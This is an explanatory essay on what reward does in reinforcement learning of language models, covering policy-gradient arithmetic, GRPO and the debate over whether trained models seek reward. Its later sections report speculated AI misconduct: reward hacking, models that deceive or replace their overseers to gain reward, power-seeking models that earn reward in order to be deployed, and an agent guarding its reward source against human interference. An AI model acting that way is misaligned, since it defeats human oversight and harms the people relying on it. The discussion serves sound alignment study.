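# Do Networks Want Reward? What Reward Does in Training and What Trained Models Seek

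## Two accounts of what reward does

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure uses the scores to change how the program will act next time. The score is called reward, a word the field took from psychology and neuroscience, as ACM (2025) noted when it gave the Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, two founders of the method. Companies now use reinforcement learning on their leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People explain how reinforcement learning works in two quite different ways.

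*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) gives a lay version of the usual explanation, which compares training a computer to training a dog. You say "sit" and give the dog a biscuit if it sits. The dog likes biscuits, learns that sitting brings them, and sits more often. In the same way, the explanation goes, a computer gets "reward" when it does something we like, and over time it does more of what we like so that it can get more reward.

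Ringer wrote this down in order to reject it, but respected sources use similar language. ACM's account of the method describes an agent that receives a reward signal and aims to maximize the long-run total, and adds that animal trainers have known the idea for thousands of years. The Associated Press story *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025) also began with the training of dogs and horses. Textbooks use similar wording even for machines that plainly have no desires. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the subject with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It scores 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the heater on and off at random. After many tries, the agent "discovers" that heating a cold room "leads to more reward", and it settles on a sensible rule. Readers don't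 take this to mean that the thermostat wants reward. It is much easier to take the shorthand literally with a language model, because it can write fluently about its own wishes.

### The same training as a program runs it

The thermostat's policy is its rule for when to switch on the heater. More generally, a policy maps a system's input to probabilities over its possible next actions. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, which takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities, so changing the weights changes the policy.

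An episode is one attempt at a task. Lambert counts a single prompt to a chatbot and its finished answer as a complete episode, but an episode can take many steps when a model searches the web or repairs software. Reward is the number the training program assigns to the attempt, and the grader is whatever produces that number, such as a person, a set of software tests or another network.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a manual based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, describes one round of training step by step. Suppose the task is school mathematics. The program draws a batch of problems from a dataset. The current policy writes several solutions to each problem, say eight, picking one token at a time according to its probabilities, and the program records the probability of every token picked. The program passes only finished solutions to the grader, which checks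 the final answers and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. The program compares each score with the average for the same problem. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better solutions slightly more probable and those of the worse ones slightly less. The updated policy writes the solutions for the next batch.

Verma also prints this round as a short piece of code, and no line of it gives the policy a reward as input. The call that generates the solutions takes the policy, the problems, the number of solutions wanted and a setting for randomness. The next line computes the rewards from the finished text, and the code then uses them in the calculation that changes the weights.

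Engineers often split the work between separate pieces of software as well. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how such training runs are managed, lists separate components for the workers that generate attempts, the evaluators that compute reward and the learner that updates the weights. After each update, the learner has to send the new weights to the workers. Verma warns that if this transfer fails, an old version of the network keeps generating attempts while the learner adjusts a newer one. A small lag does no harm, since the method allows a few updates on the same batch, but a large one corrupts the training without any visible error.

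Ordinary supervised training uses examples that people supply beforehand, but here the network's own output becomes its training data, in what *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "generate–evaluate–update loop". The network can therefore build only on things it already does at least occasionally. Verma learned this from a failed run in which the task was far beyond the starting model. Every attempt scored zero, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. A hungry dog that keeps missing out on the biscuit may get restless and try something new. Verma's loop had no equivalent response, because all the attempts had the same score and the optimizer had no better one to make more likely. The remedy was an easier starting task, at which some attempts succeeded.

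### What comes before, and who does the grading

Unlike the thermostat, a language model has already learned a great deal when it enters this loop. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast quantity of text, mostly from the web. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at the end of pretraining. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a calendar entry for 2009. It has the relevant knowledge, but it is continuing a document and has not yet learned to answer a question. Pretraining text also includes plenty of writing about AI systems, how people train them, and reward, so a language model can pick up the concept of reward before any grader has scored its output.

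Developers then shape the pretrained network, partly through reinforcement learning, which takes two main forms. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the network on human preferences. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model that can respond to a user's questions. Next, they collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict such judgments. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score the answers with the reward model, and update the language model's weights. The score in this last step is usually the reward model's prediction of what people would have preferred, and nobody reads the individual answers.

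The newer form, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and coding. The program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, notes that human judgments are noisy and differ from person to person. Automatic checks are often less noisy, it adds, but successes may be rare, and the checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. In both forms, therefore, an answer can score well without being what the developers hoped for.

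### Wanting reward and being changed by it

Taken literally, the dog story gives the incentive account, in which a model learns because it wants reward, and it acts to get that reward. The program loop gives the reinforcement account, in which reward changes the weights so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely, whether or not the model wants anything.

Two writers presented the reinforcement account to AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Turner (2022) did so in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Ringer restated part of Turner's case in plainer terms the same year. Ringer asks the reader to imagine, for the sake of argument, that the network is conscious. It wakes with no memories, takes some actions and blacks out. It then wakes again with no memories, its mind slightly altered, and takes more actions. Nobody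 ever gives it anything. Ringer replaces the biscuit story with one in which someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the ones that don't. In time this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever ate a biscuit. On this view, reward selects among possible versions of the network rather than offering the network an incentive.

Readers who commented on *Models Don't Get Reward* found several faults in the breeding story too. The usual training methods adjust one network bit by bit, whereas a breeder culls a population. The network's current state limits where those adjustments can lead, and training may never reach a version that would score very well because every version near it scores badly.

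Another reader defended the original dog analogy. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while the brain receives a signal from the tongue and nose. That signal sets off chemical changes that make the brain rearrange itself, which is rather close to what an optimizer does to a network. A third reader thought real dog training was a mixture, in which the dog expects a biscuit and is also reshaped by what happened after it sat, because a dog that only wanted biscuits would stop sitting once they stopped coming, and trained dogs go on sitting. These are remarks in a comment thread and nobody ran an experiment, but they identify the right difference. A dog can remember yesterday's biscuit and sit today in hope of another, whereas in the standard training loop the network begins each attempt with no record of its earlier scores apart from the changes they left in its weights. The reinforcement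 part of dog training therefore applies directly to networks, but it would take further investigation to learn whether networks have any counterpart to the dog's expectation.

The claim that the model never sees reward also needs limits. Many training methods add a second network, often called a critic, that learns to predict reward. Engineers commonly let the critic and the policy share weights, so information about reward also shapes the policy that way. Ringer replied that the policy still only observes its surroundings and acts. That seems right for the common methods, but Ringer conceded one clear exception, the Decision Transformer, which takes reward as an explicit input. So the claim describes how most people build these systems, though an engineer could build one differently. Even then, a score that the network reads as input would serve a different purpose from a score that the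 optimizer uses to change the weights.

### Three questions that people run together

A good deal of the argument about whether models want reward comes from treating three questions as one:

- What makes the network change during training?
- What are the people who designed the training aiming at?
- What does the finished model pursue?

A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Ringer discusses, shows how much the answers can differ. The researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent scored when it reached the coin. The optimizer changed the network to make the moves that came before a score more likely. The designers wanted an agent that collects coins. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right, so it had learned to pursue, if "pursue" is the right word, something other than the coin or the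 reward.

Ringer thought the reinforcement account made this result less puzzling. One commenter was unpersuaded, and had a point. If you use biscuits to teach a dog arithmetic, and every sum comes to 6, the dog will learn to put its paw on the 6. The training doesn't settle whether the dog should learn to add or to choose 6, and that is true whether or not the dog wants biscuits. The training in the experiment was ambiguous in the same way, so the result is poor evidence for one account over the other.

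On the first question, the reinforcement account describes the program. The program turns scores into weight changes, and the calculation has no term for what the network wants. The designers do aim at high reward, as a stand-in for good answers or working code, and the word "maximize" fits their search for a better policy.

None of this settles what the finished model pursues. A model could seek reward without ever seeing it, so Ringer was wrong to argue that any learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward because the model doesn't even see the reward. A student who never sees a marked exam paper can still write to please the examiner. Similarly, a language model may hold beliefs about what graders like, from its pretraining or from the look of the task, and choose its answer accordingly. If such answers score well, the optimizer makes them more likely and strengthens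 whatever in the network produced them. Reinforcement could therefore produce a model that seeks reward, just as it could produce a model with other goals.

Several kinds of model would do well in the same training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A model that seeks reward for its own sake would do well. A model that wants long-run power, and earns reward so that its developers will deploy it, could do about equally well. So could a model with a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to score well with the grader. A model with the motives its developers intended is at some disadvantage wherever the grader makes mistakes. Which kind emerges also depends on what the network was inclined to do beforehand and on how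 long and hard the developers train it.

These models cannot be distinguished by their scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, argues that motives matter because nearly identical behavior in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) accordingly reserves the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper notes that a model can score highly without any internal notion of reward, but it found that some versions of OpenAI's o3 tested partway through training did fit the definition.

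## How a reward number changes a network's weights

Most of the reinforcement learning that developers now run on language models uses some form of policy gradient, a family of training methods that raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they scored. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace four current algorithms back to a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one sampled action, the rule is:

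change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action

In symbols, Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where θ stands for the weights and πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token.

Engineers choose the step size α, a small positive number that scales how far one update moves the weights. The grader assigns the reward r. The baseline b is a reference score, often the average score on the same problem, so r − b measures how much better or worse an attempt did than usual.

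The gradient lists, for every weight in the network, the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled action would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving the weights in the gradient's direction makes the action more likely, and moving them in the opposite direction makes it less likely. In *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject, Lambert matches the gradient to the question "which action?" and the score to "how good was it?"

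The logarithm corrects for how often each answer is sampled. Suppose the designers want to raise the average reward, which is the sum, over every possible answer, of the answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program works from a sample, which contains common answers more often than rare ones. The gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and this division exactly offsets the extra appearances of common answers. The logarithm also turns the probability of a whole answer, which is a product of token probabilities, into a sum that the program can handle token by token.

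Reward is only a number in this calculation. The sample code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each attempt, multiplies each total by that attempt's score, and computes the gradient from the result. It gets those log-probabilities by running the network over the finished text a second time, and the text doesn't include the score on either pass.

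If rewards are only 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, the update makes successful attempts more likely, and failed attempts have no effect on it. Marek and Ryabinin point out that when the attempts also come from a fixed copy of the network, this is the same as supervised training on the successful ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy-gradient method with one that discards the failures and trains on the rest as ordinary examples. People rarely say that a model in supervised training wants its examples, and the arithmetic is no more reason to say that a model trained this way with rewards wants reward.

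### Two answers at even odds

An update to a very small network is simple enough to calculate by hand. This example network answers one question with either A or B, and its only two weights are the scores of those answers. Both scores start at 0. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so equal scores give 50% each.

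The program samples A, and the grader returns a reward of 1. The step size is also 1, and there is no baseline. In this kind of network, the gradient for A's score is 1 minus A's probability, or +0.5, and the gradient for B's score is minus B's probability, or −0.5. Each score changes by its gradient times the reward times the step size, so A's score becomes +0.5 and B's becomes −0.5. A's new probability is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.649 / 2.255, or about 73%.

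Suppose the program samples A again and A again scores 1. The same reward now produces a smaller gradient, about ±0.27, because A was already likely. A's probability rises to about 82%. As A approaches certainty, the changes shrink toward zero, though each sample of A still scores 1.

If the program had sampled B at the start, with a reward of 0, the update would have been zero and the network would have learned nothing. Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. With a baseline of 0.5, the average reward at the start, sampling A gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which moves A's score by +0.25 and B's by −0.25 and raises A's probability to about 62%. Sampling B gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which changes both scores by the same amounts as sampling A did. Without the baseline, A's score would have risen by 0.5 if A was sampled and by nothing if B was, which also averages 0.25. The baseline therefore keeps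 the average update the same, but here the update no longer depends on which option is sampled.

Lambert gives the general proof. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer must lower the probability of others, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy. Multiplying that gradient by any fixed number leaves the average at zero.

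A grader that gives 1 to everything should therefore teach the network nothing on average. Marek and Ryabinin show how this goes wrong in practice. The software that writes the attempts and the software that computes the gradients usually run slightly different copies of the network, for instance because one rounds its numbers more coarsely, so the terms no longer cancel. A constant reward then pulls the network toward the copy that wrote the attempts. That copy receives the new weights, and the error builds up with each update.

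In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a number puzzle while deliberately disturbing the copy that wrote the attempts. Of the three reward schemes they tried in this setting, rewards of 1 and 0 gave the least stable training, and rewards measured relative to the group's average gave the most stable. This difference makes sense if reward is a multiplier on a weight change, because adding the same amount to every score then changes the size of each update. The same addition leaves an agent's incentives unchanged, so viewing reward as an incentive gives no reason to expect the difference.

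### Scoring attempts against each other

The baseline can come from several places. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the older standard method, gets it from a critic, the second network that predicts reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead compares several attempts at the same problem, as Verma's training loop does. For each attempt, it computes:

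value = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Researchers call this value the advantage, and it replaces reward minus baseline in the update. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are.

If two of eight attempts at a problem pass with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.25. The squared distance from that average is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. The average of these eight squared distances is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each pass and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure.

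These figures use the formula in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of attempts. The sample code in Lambert's textbook calls a library function that by default divides by one less than that number, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. For groups of a fixed size, the difference only rescales the step.

A common variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives both versions for groups of eight.

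| Attempts that pass | GRPO, each pass | GRPO, each failure | Dr. GRPO, each pass | Dr. GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

A pass earns a reward of 1 in every row, but its effect on the weights ranges from large to none. When all eight attempts pass, each reward equals the average, so every value is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The network then learns nothing from the group, even though every attempt received the full reward.

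The result is the same when all eight attempts fail, as happened in Verma's run, where the reward stayed at 0.000. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that many programs add a separate penalty for drifting too far from the starting network, which still applies in this case. The paper's own training program collects attempts with nonzero values and updates the network only when it has enough of them.

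GRPO and similar algorithms were the usual choice in published work in 2025 and 2026. Lambert calls GRPO the go-to algorithm for language models and says DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model popularized it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a variation of GRPO in both of Mellum2's reinforcement learning stages, and *More Than a Score* (2026) uses the standard formula to train a model that recommends products.

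There is less agreement about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as widely used, and *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it throughout. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports training a single model both with and without the division, using the Dr. GRPO version in every stage but the last. Some drop the division because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the argument for keeping it, which is that a problem solved once in eight tries may be just the one worth learning from.

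The largest companies publish few details of their methods, so this picture comes mainly from open models and academic papers. The newer variants all still multiply a gradient by a score, and differ mostly in how they keep training stable when the copies of the network drift apart.

### Which words get the credit

A solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, but the grader returns one number for all of them. Working out which parts of the attempt were responsible for that number is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO handles it crudely, by giving every token in the attempt the same value.

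If a model takes several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, the update makes those wrong turns more likely too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about this in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, calling it "sucking supervision through a straw." He said a person would instead go back over the solution and decide which parts had been good ideas.

The complaint is fair for a single attempt, but the updates add up over many attempts. In the earlier group of two passes and six failures, the word "well" might turn up by chance in one pass and three failures. The pass contributes +1.73 and the three failures contribute −0.58 each, which comes to zero. If "well" had appeared by chance in both passes and no failures, the update would have favored it, but in the next group luck is as likely to go the other way. Over many groups, the updates therefore don't lastingly favor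 or disfavor a word that is unrelated to the score. Marek and Ryabinin put this in mathematical terms by showing that the learning signal is the covariance between the reward and the gradient for a token, a measure of how far the two vary together.

The update reinforces any habit that regularly accompanies high scores, whether or not the habit helped, because the program cannot distinguish a cause of success from something that merely accompanies it. If the solutions that pass tend to open with a restatement of the problem, for example, the update will favor restating the problem. A phrase that appears in all eight attempts stays as common as it was, because the eight values always add up to zero.

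OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company unintentionally rewarded ChatGPT for mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the outputs containing the words higher.

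The habit also spread. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as the creature words increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. One likely reason is that the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change made for one situation can affect another. OpenAI also found the words in text that it used for later supervised training, which gave the habit a second way to spread, and its figures don't separate the two. The company attributes the episode to "many small incentives", but its explanation covers only which outputs scored higher and what training then made more common, and doesn't depend on the model wanting anything.

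Dividing by answer length can similarly create unintended habits. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a four-token answer gets a push of one quarter, and each token in a seven-token answer gets one seventh. Tokens in a long wrong answer are therefore pushed down less than tokens in a short wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that biases of this sort can make a model overthink. Dr. GRPO also drops this division.

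One way to assign credit more precisely is PPO's critic, which estimates the expected score at each token, so different parts of an attempt can get different values. Another is to have a grader score every step, but Karpathy told Patel that this is hard to automate. Developers often use a language model as the judge, and training then reinforces answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one run, the scores suddenly jumped to perfect because the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. The update worked as designed, making the nonsense more common because it had scored well.

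### What the program never samples

The judge overrated strings like "dhdhdhdh", but this could not affect training until an attempt contained one. An update has one term for each sampled action, so the reward for an unsampled action has no effect on the weights, whether it is 1 or 1,000.

An answer that the policy gives once in a million tries would take about 125,000 groups of eight attempts, on average, to appear for the first time. Until then, the reward for that answer has no effect on the weights, because the update uses only rewards that attempts have collected. A competition with an advertised prize is different, because a person can read about the prize and decide to try for it without ever having won it.

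Exploration means trying enough different actions to find the good ones. In a language model, it comes mainly from randomness in how tokens are picked. In the exercises for *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert has students vary this randomness as they train a small model to spell words backwards. With too little randomness, the attempts in a group are so alike that the model can't learn from comparing them, and with too much, many attempts are malformed. Pretraining also affects exploration because it largely determines what the model is likely to try at the start.

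Despite this restriction, a policy can still find new solutions. A long solution can be new even though each of its steps is fairly ordinary, and Karpathy credits reinforcement learning with finding solutions that people might never have come up with. Training also changes what the policy will sample next. Suppose a solution needs two steps, each with a probability of 1%, so that both occur once in 10,000 attempts. If the grader gives some credit for the first step, and training raises that step's probability to 50%, the full solution will turn up about once in 200 attempts. If the grader gives no credit until both steps are in place, the policy has to sample both by chance before training can reinforce either.

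Training can also indirectly change behavior that the program never sampled. Lowering a failed answer's probability frees some probability for the other answers, but most of it goes to those that were already likely. Suppose answer A has a probability of 50%, B has 49.9% and C has 0.1%. The program samples A, and reward minus baseline is −1. By the same arithmetic as before, B's score rises by 0.499 and C's by only 0.001. Shared weights can also spread a habit to situations where no attempt ever earned a reward for it, as the goblin example suggests.

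Some safeguards make rare actions even harder to learn. Programs often update the weights several times on the same batch of attempts, and PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token up once its probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly 10% or 20%. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the rare token may be a key step in the reasoning. Developers have since made variants such as DAPO, which sets a higher upper limit, and CISPO, which keeps some push on every token.

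### Does reward reinforce "whatever computations occurred"?

The formula raises the probability of the sampled action by changing whichever weights would help to do that. People who reject the incentive account sometimes say that reward reinforces whatever computations occurred before it. This is a reasonable first approximation, but the formula contains no such rule.

Adding one weight to the two-answer network is enough to show the difference. The weight connects a new unit to A's score. The unit's value is 1 when the question contains an even number and 0 when it doesn't. The weight starts at 0, so at first the unit has no influence on the answer.

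The program now samples A on an even question and the grader returns 1. The gradient for the new weight is 0.5 × 1, so with a step size of 1 and no baseline the weight goes from 0 to 0.5. If we hold the other weights fixed for simplicity, A's probability is now about 62% on even questions and still 50% on odd ones. The update has made the network use evenness in choosing its answer, which it did not do during the attempt that earned the reward.

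The slogan also fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a different unit was on during the attempt and favored B, but the program, which picks at random, picked A. When A scores well, the update weakens that unit's connection to B, so the unit has less influence even though it was on before the reward.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner added a correction saying that reward's role is not generally limited to reinforcing existing computations. The revised text says that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and that this creates new patterns of thought in the agent. This wording fits the formula better, because the formula is written in terms of actions and situations.

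There is some truth in the old slogan, though, because the program computes each gradient from the network as it currently is. In the example, the unit for evenness had to exist and be on before the update could connect it to anything. If it had been off, the gradient for its weight would have been zero. A network that already represents an idea can therefore learn to act on it much more readily than one that would have to develop the idea first.

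The slogan is closest to the truth when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The written steps are sampled tokens like any others, so if the attempt scores well, the update directly raises the probability of each one. Reasoning that the network does internally without writing it out has no term of its own in the formula, so training changes it only through its effect on the words the model writes.

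## What people mean when they say that a model maximizes reward

The rule that changes a network's weights has no term for what the network wants, but the usual definition of reinforcement learning sounds as though it should have one. Turner opens *Reward is not the optimization target* with that definition, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's best-known textbook. Sutton and Barto define the subject as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". They don't say who or what does the maximizing, and there are three candidates:

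- The researchers aim at high reward. They set the task, choose the grader and look for a policy that scores well.
- The learning algorithm has high reward as its objective, in the mathematical sense that its steps tend to raise the average score.
- The trained policy aims at reward. It chooses an action because of the reward it expects to follow.

An example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook, shows that the first two can be true when the third is false. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It senses only whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when its battery is low it can also go and recharge.

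Suppose that a successful search brings in two cans, waiting brings in one, and each search has an even chance of draining the battery by one level. If the robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, it spends two-thirds of its time searching and one-third recharging, so it earns 2/3 × 2, or about 1.33, per period. Always waiting earns 1, and always searching earns 0.75 because of the rescues. Of the six fixed rules the robot could follow, only the first earns more than 1.

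The best policy is therefore to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. A robot that follows this policy maximizes reward as defined. But the policy contains no estimate of reward and no mention of cans, so the robot can't be choosing its actions for the sake of reward. The third reading therefore doesn't follow from the definition. It could still be true of a language model, which is big enough to represent its grader, but we would need evidence to show that.

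### What the textbook calls an agent

Sutton and Barto move between the readings. They write, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward," and soon afterwards, "we seek to maximize the expected return", where the return is, in the simplest case, the total reward in an episode. The second sentence is about the researchers and is plainly true. The first is reasonable as a description of the algorithm's objective, but "always" is too strong, since Verma's failed run was also reinforcement learning and the model learned nothing.

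The word "agent" is also confusing. In the textbook, the agent is both the learner and the decision maker, and everything else is the environment. When a company trains a language model, the optimizer does the learning and the policy makes the decisions. We can fairly say that the two together receive reward, because the optimizer does. But users of the finished chatbot normally deal only with the policy, whose weights are now fixed, and the optimizer is no longer running, so what was true of the textbook's agent may not be true of the chatbot.

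Much of the textbook's practical advice is sound on either account of reward. Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. That could happen because the program wants the reward for each capture, or because the updates make captures more likely.

They also describe reward as a way of telling the agent what you want it to achieve. Turner objects to this too, arguing that rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever in its network recognizes trash and moves toward it, and doesn't tell the robot how good a tidy room is.

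### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a more ambitious claim. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...". For example, a squirrel that keeps hunger down has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. A kitchen robot with the "singular goal" of maximizing a signal that measures cleanliness has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and perhaps persuade small children to make less mess.

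This sounds like the third reading, but the argument requires only that behavior which scores well in a complicated world must show these abilities. A squirrel that simply liked burying nuts and disliked thieves could do as well as one that calculated its future hunger. Silver and colleagues write that the paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent" and deals with the problem the agent has to solve. They also cite AlphaZero, which received 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and which discovered new openings in Go. Its results show how much training on a simple score can produce, but not whether AlphaZero aimed at the +1, at winning or at neither, since the +1 and the win always came together.

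Silver and colleagues define reward as "a special scalar observation", a number the agent receives along with everything else it observes. This could mislead a reader who is thinking of chatbots, because a chatbot's policy usually receives no such number.

### Warnings about reward maximizers

People who worry about dangerous AI have more reason to care about the third reading, because a powerful system that really aimed at reward might take control of whatever supplies the reward. Turner writes in a later essay that prominent thinkers in 2022 were predicting disaster on this basis and seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example and makes the same criticism of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

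Yudkowsky's own text doesn't fit the charge well. *AGI Ruin*, as it is titled on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training hard on an exact loss function (a score that training tries to lower) creates an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new surroundings. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't explicitly pursue that. Turner uses the same example to argue against the idea that selecting for reward must produce something that seeks it.

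In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that a high reward does not prove good behavior, because an AI could also get it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. He writes that such an AI would be deadly "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", meaning even if training succeeded in making reward its goal. This claim concerns what a reward maximizer would do and leaves open whether training will produce one.

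Turner's reply to item 18 is a better objection than the charge about definitions. Turner agrees that nobody should want an AI that mainly values its own reward, but denies that developers need to find a reward that would be safe to maximize, because reward serves to shape the network. If so, the danger in item 18 is real but may seldom arise, which is why Turner doesn't count it among the central dangers. Whether Turner is right depends on what training produces, and definitions can't settle that.

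Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), comes closer to taking the third reading for granted. He considers AI systems that "realize they can cheat to maximize their reward" and whose main goal may then be to keep the reward coming. He compares them to laboratory animals that can press a lever to send a pleasurable current into their own brains, and keep pressing until they die of hunger or thirst. But the animals already feel pleasure, and a trained network may not have anything that would make a reward number attractive to it. Bengio says only that AI systems "may" come to seek reward in this way, so he doesn't treat it as true by definition. He also doesn't explain how training would lead a network to do so.

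In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that future systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to "act deceptively to receive higher reward". They list this separately from the possibility that such systems learn goals that carry over to situations unlike their training. Both are predictions about the trained policy, and the first is only about what it could learn to do.

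*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by researchers on the news site The Conversation, is much firmer. It describes an agent that gets its feedback from a number it sees through a camera. The agent "will never stop trying" to make sure the camera sees a 1, and will put ever more energy into protecting the camera from asteroids and human interference. The researchers say their argument rests on a handful of plausible assumptions. The argument applies to an agent that chooses its actions by estimating future reward, as the theoretical design AIXI does. An ordinary policy network doesn't have to choose that way, so applying the conclusion to one requires a separate argument that training has made it choose that way.

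### What students and newspaper readers hear

Introductory material often merges the algorithm and the policy in a single phrase. A programming book from Manning says, "The objective of an RL algorithm (i.e., the agent) is to maximize rewards." This is true of the algorithm, but the words in brackets also assign the objective to the agent. A textbook chapter, *Reinforcement Learning*, begins with the hypothesis from *Reward is enough* and says that an agent must work out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". In a university course text, the Gureckis Lab uses a student's grade to explain feedback and gives the agent the goal of learning to act in ways that earn higher rewards. A student knows about grades and can work for one, so the comparison suggests the third reading, whether or not the teacher intended it.

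Journalism can go further. *AIs could become reward junkies*, an article from the technology site The Next Web, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that receives reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses. Its owner comes home to find it pouring fluid down the sink. The article suggests that the robot may be "so bent on maximizing its fluid quota" that it ignores everything else. On the reinforcement account, pouring scored well, so the updates made pouring more common. The robot isn't clearly a "reward junkie". If it is bent on anything, it is bent on using fluid, and it might keep pouring after someone disconnected the reward.

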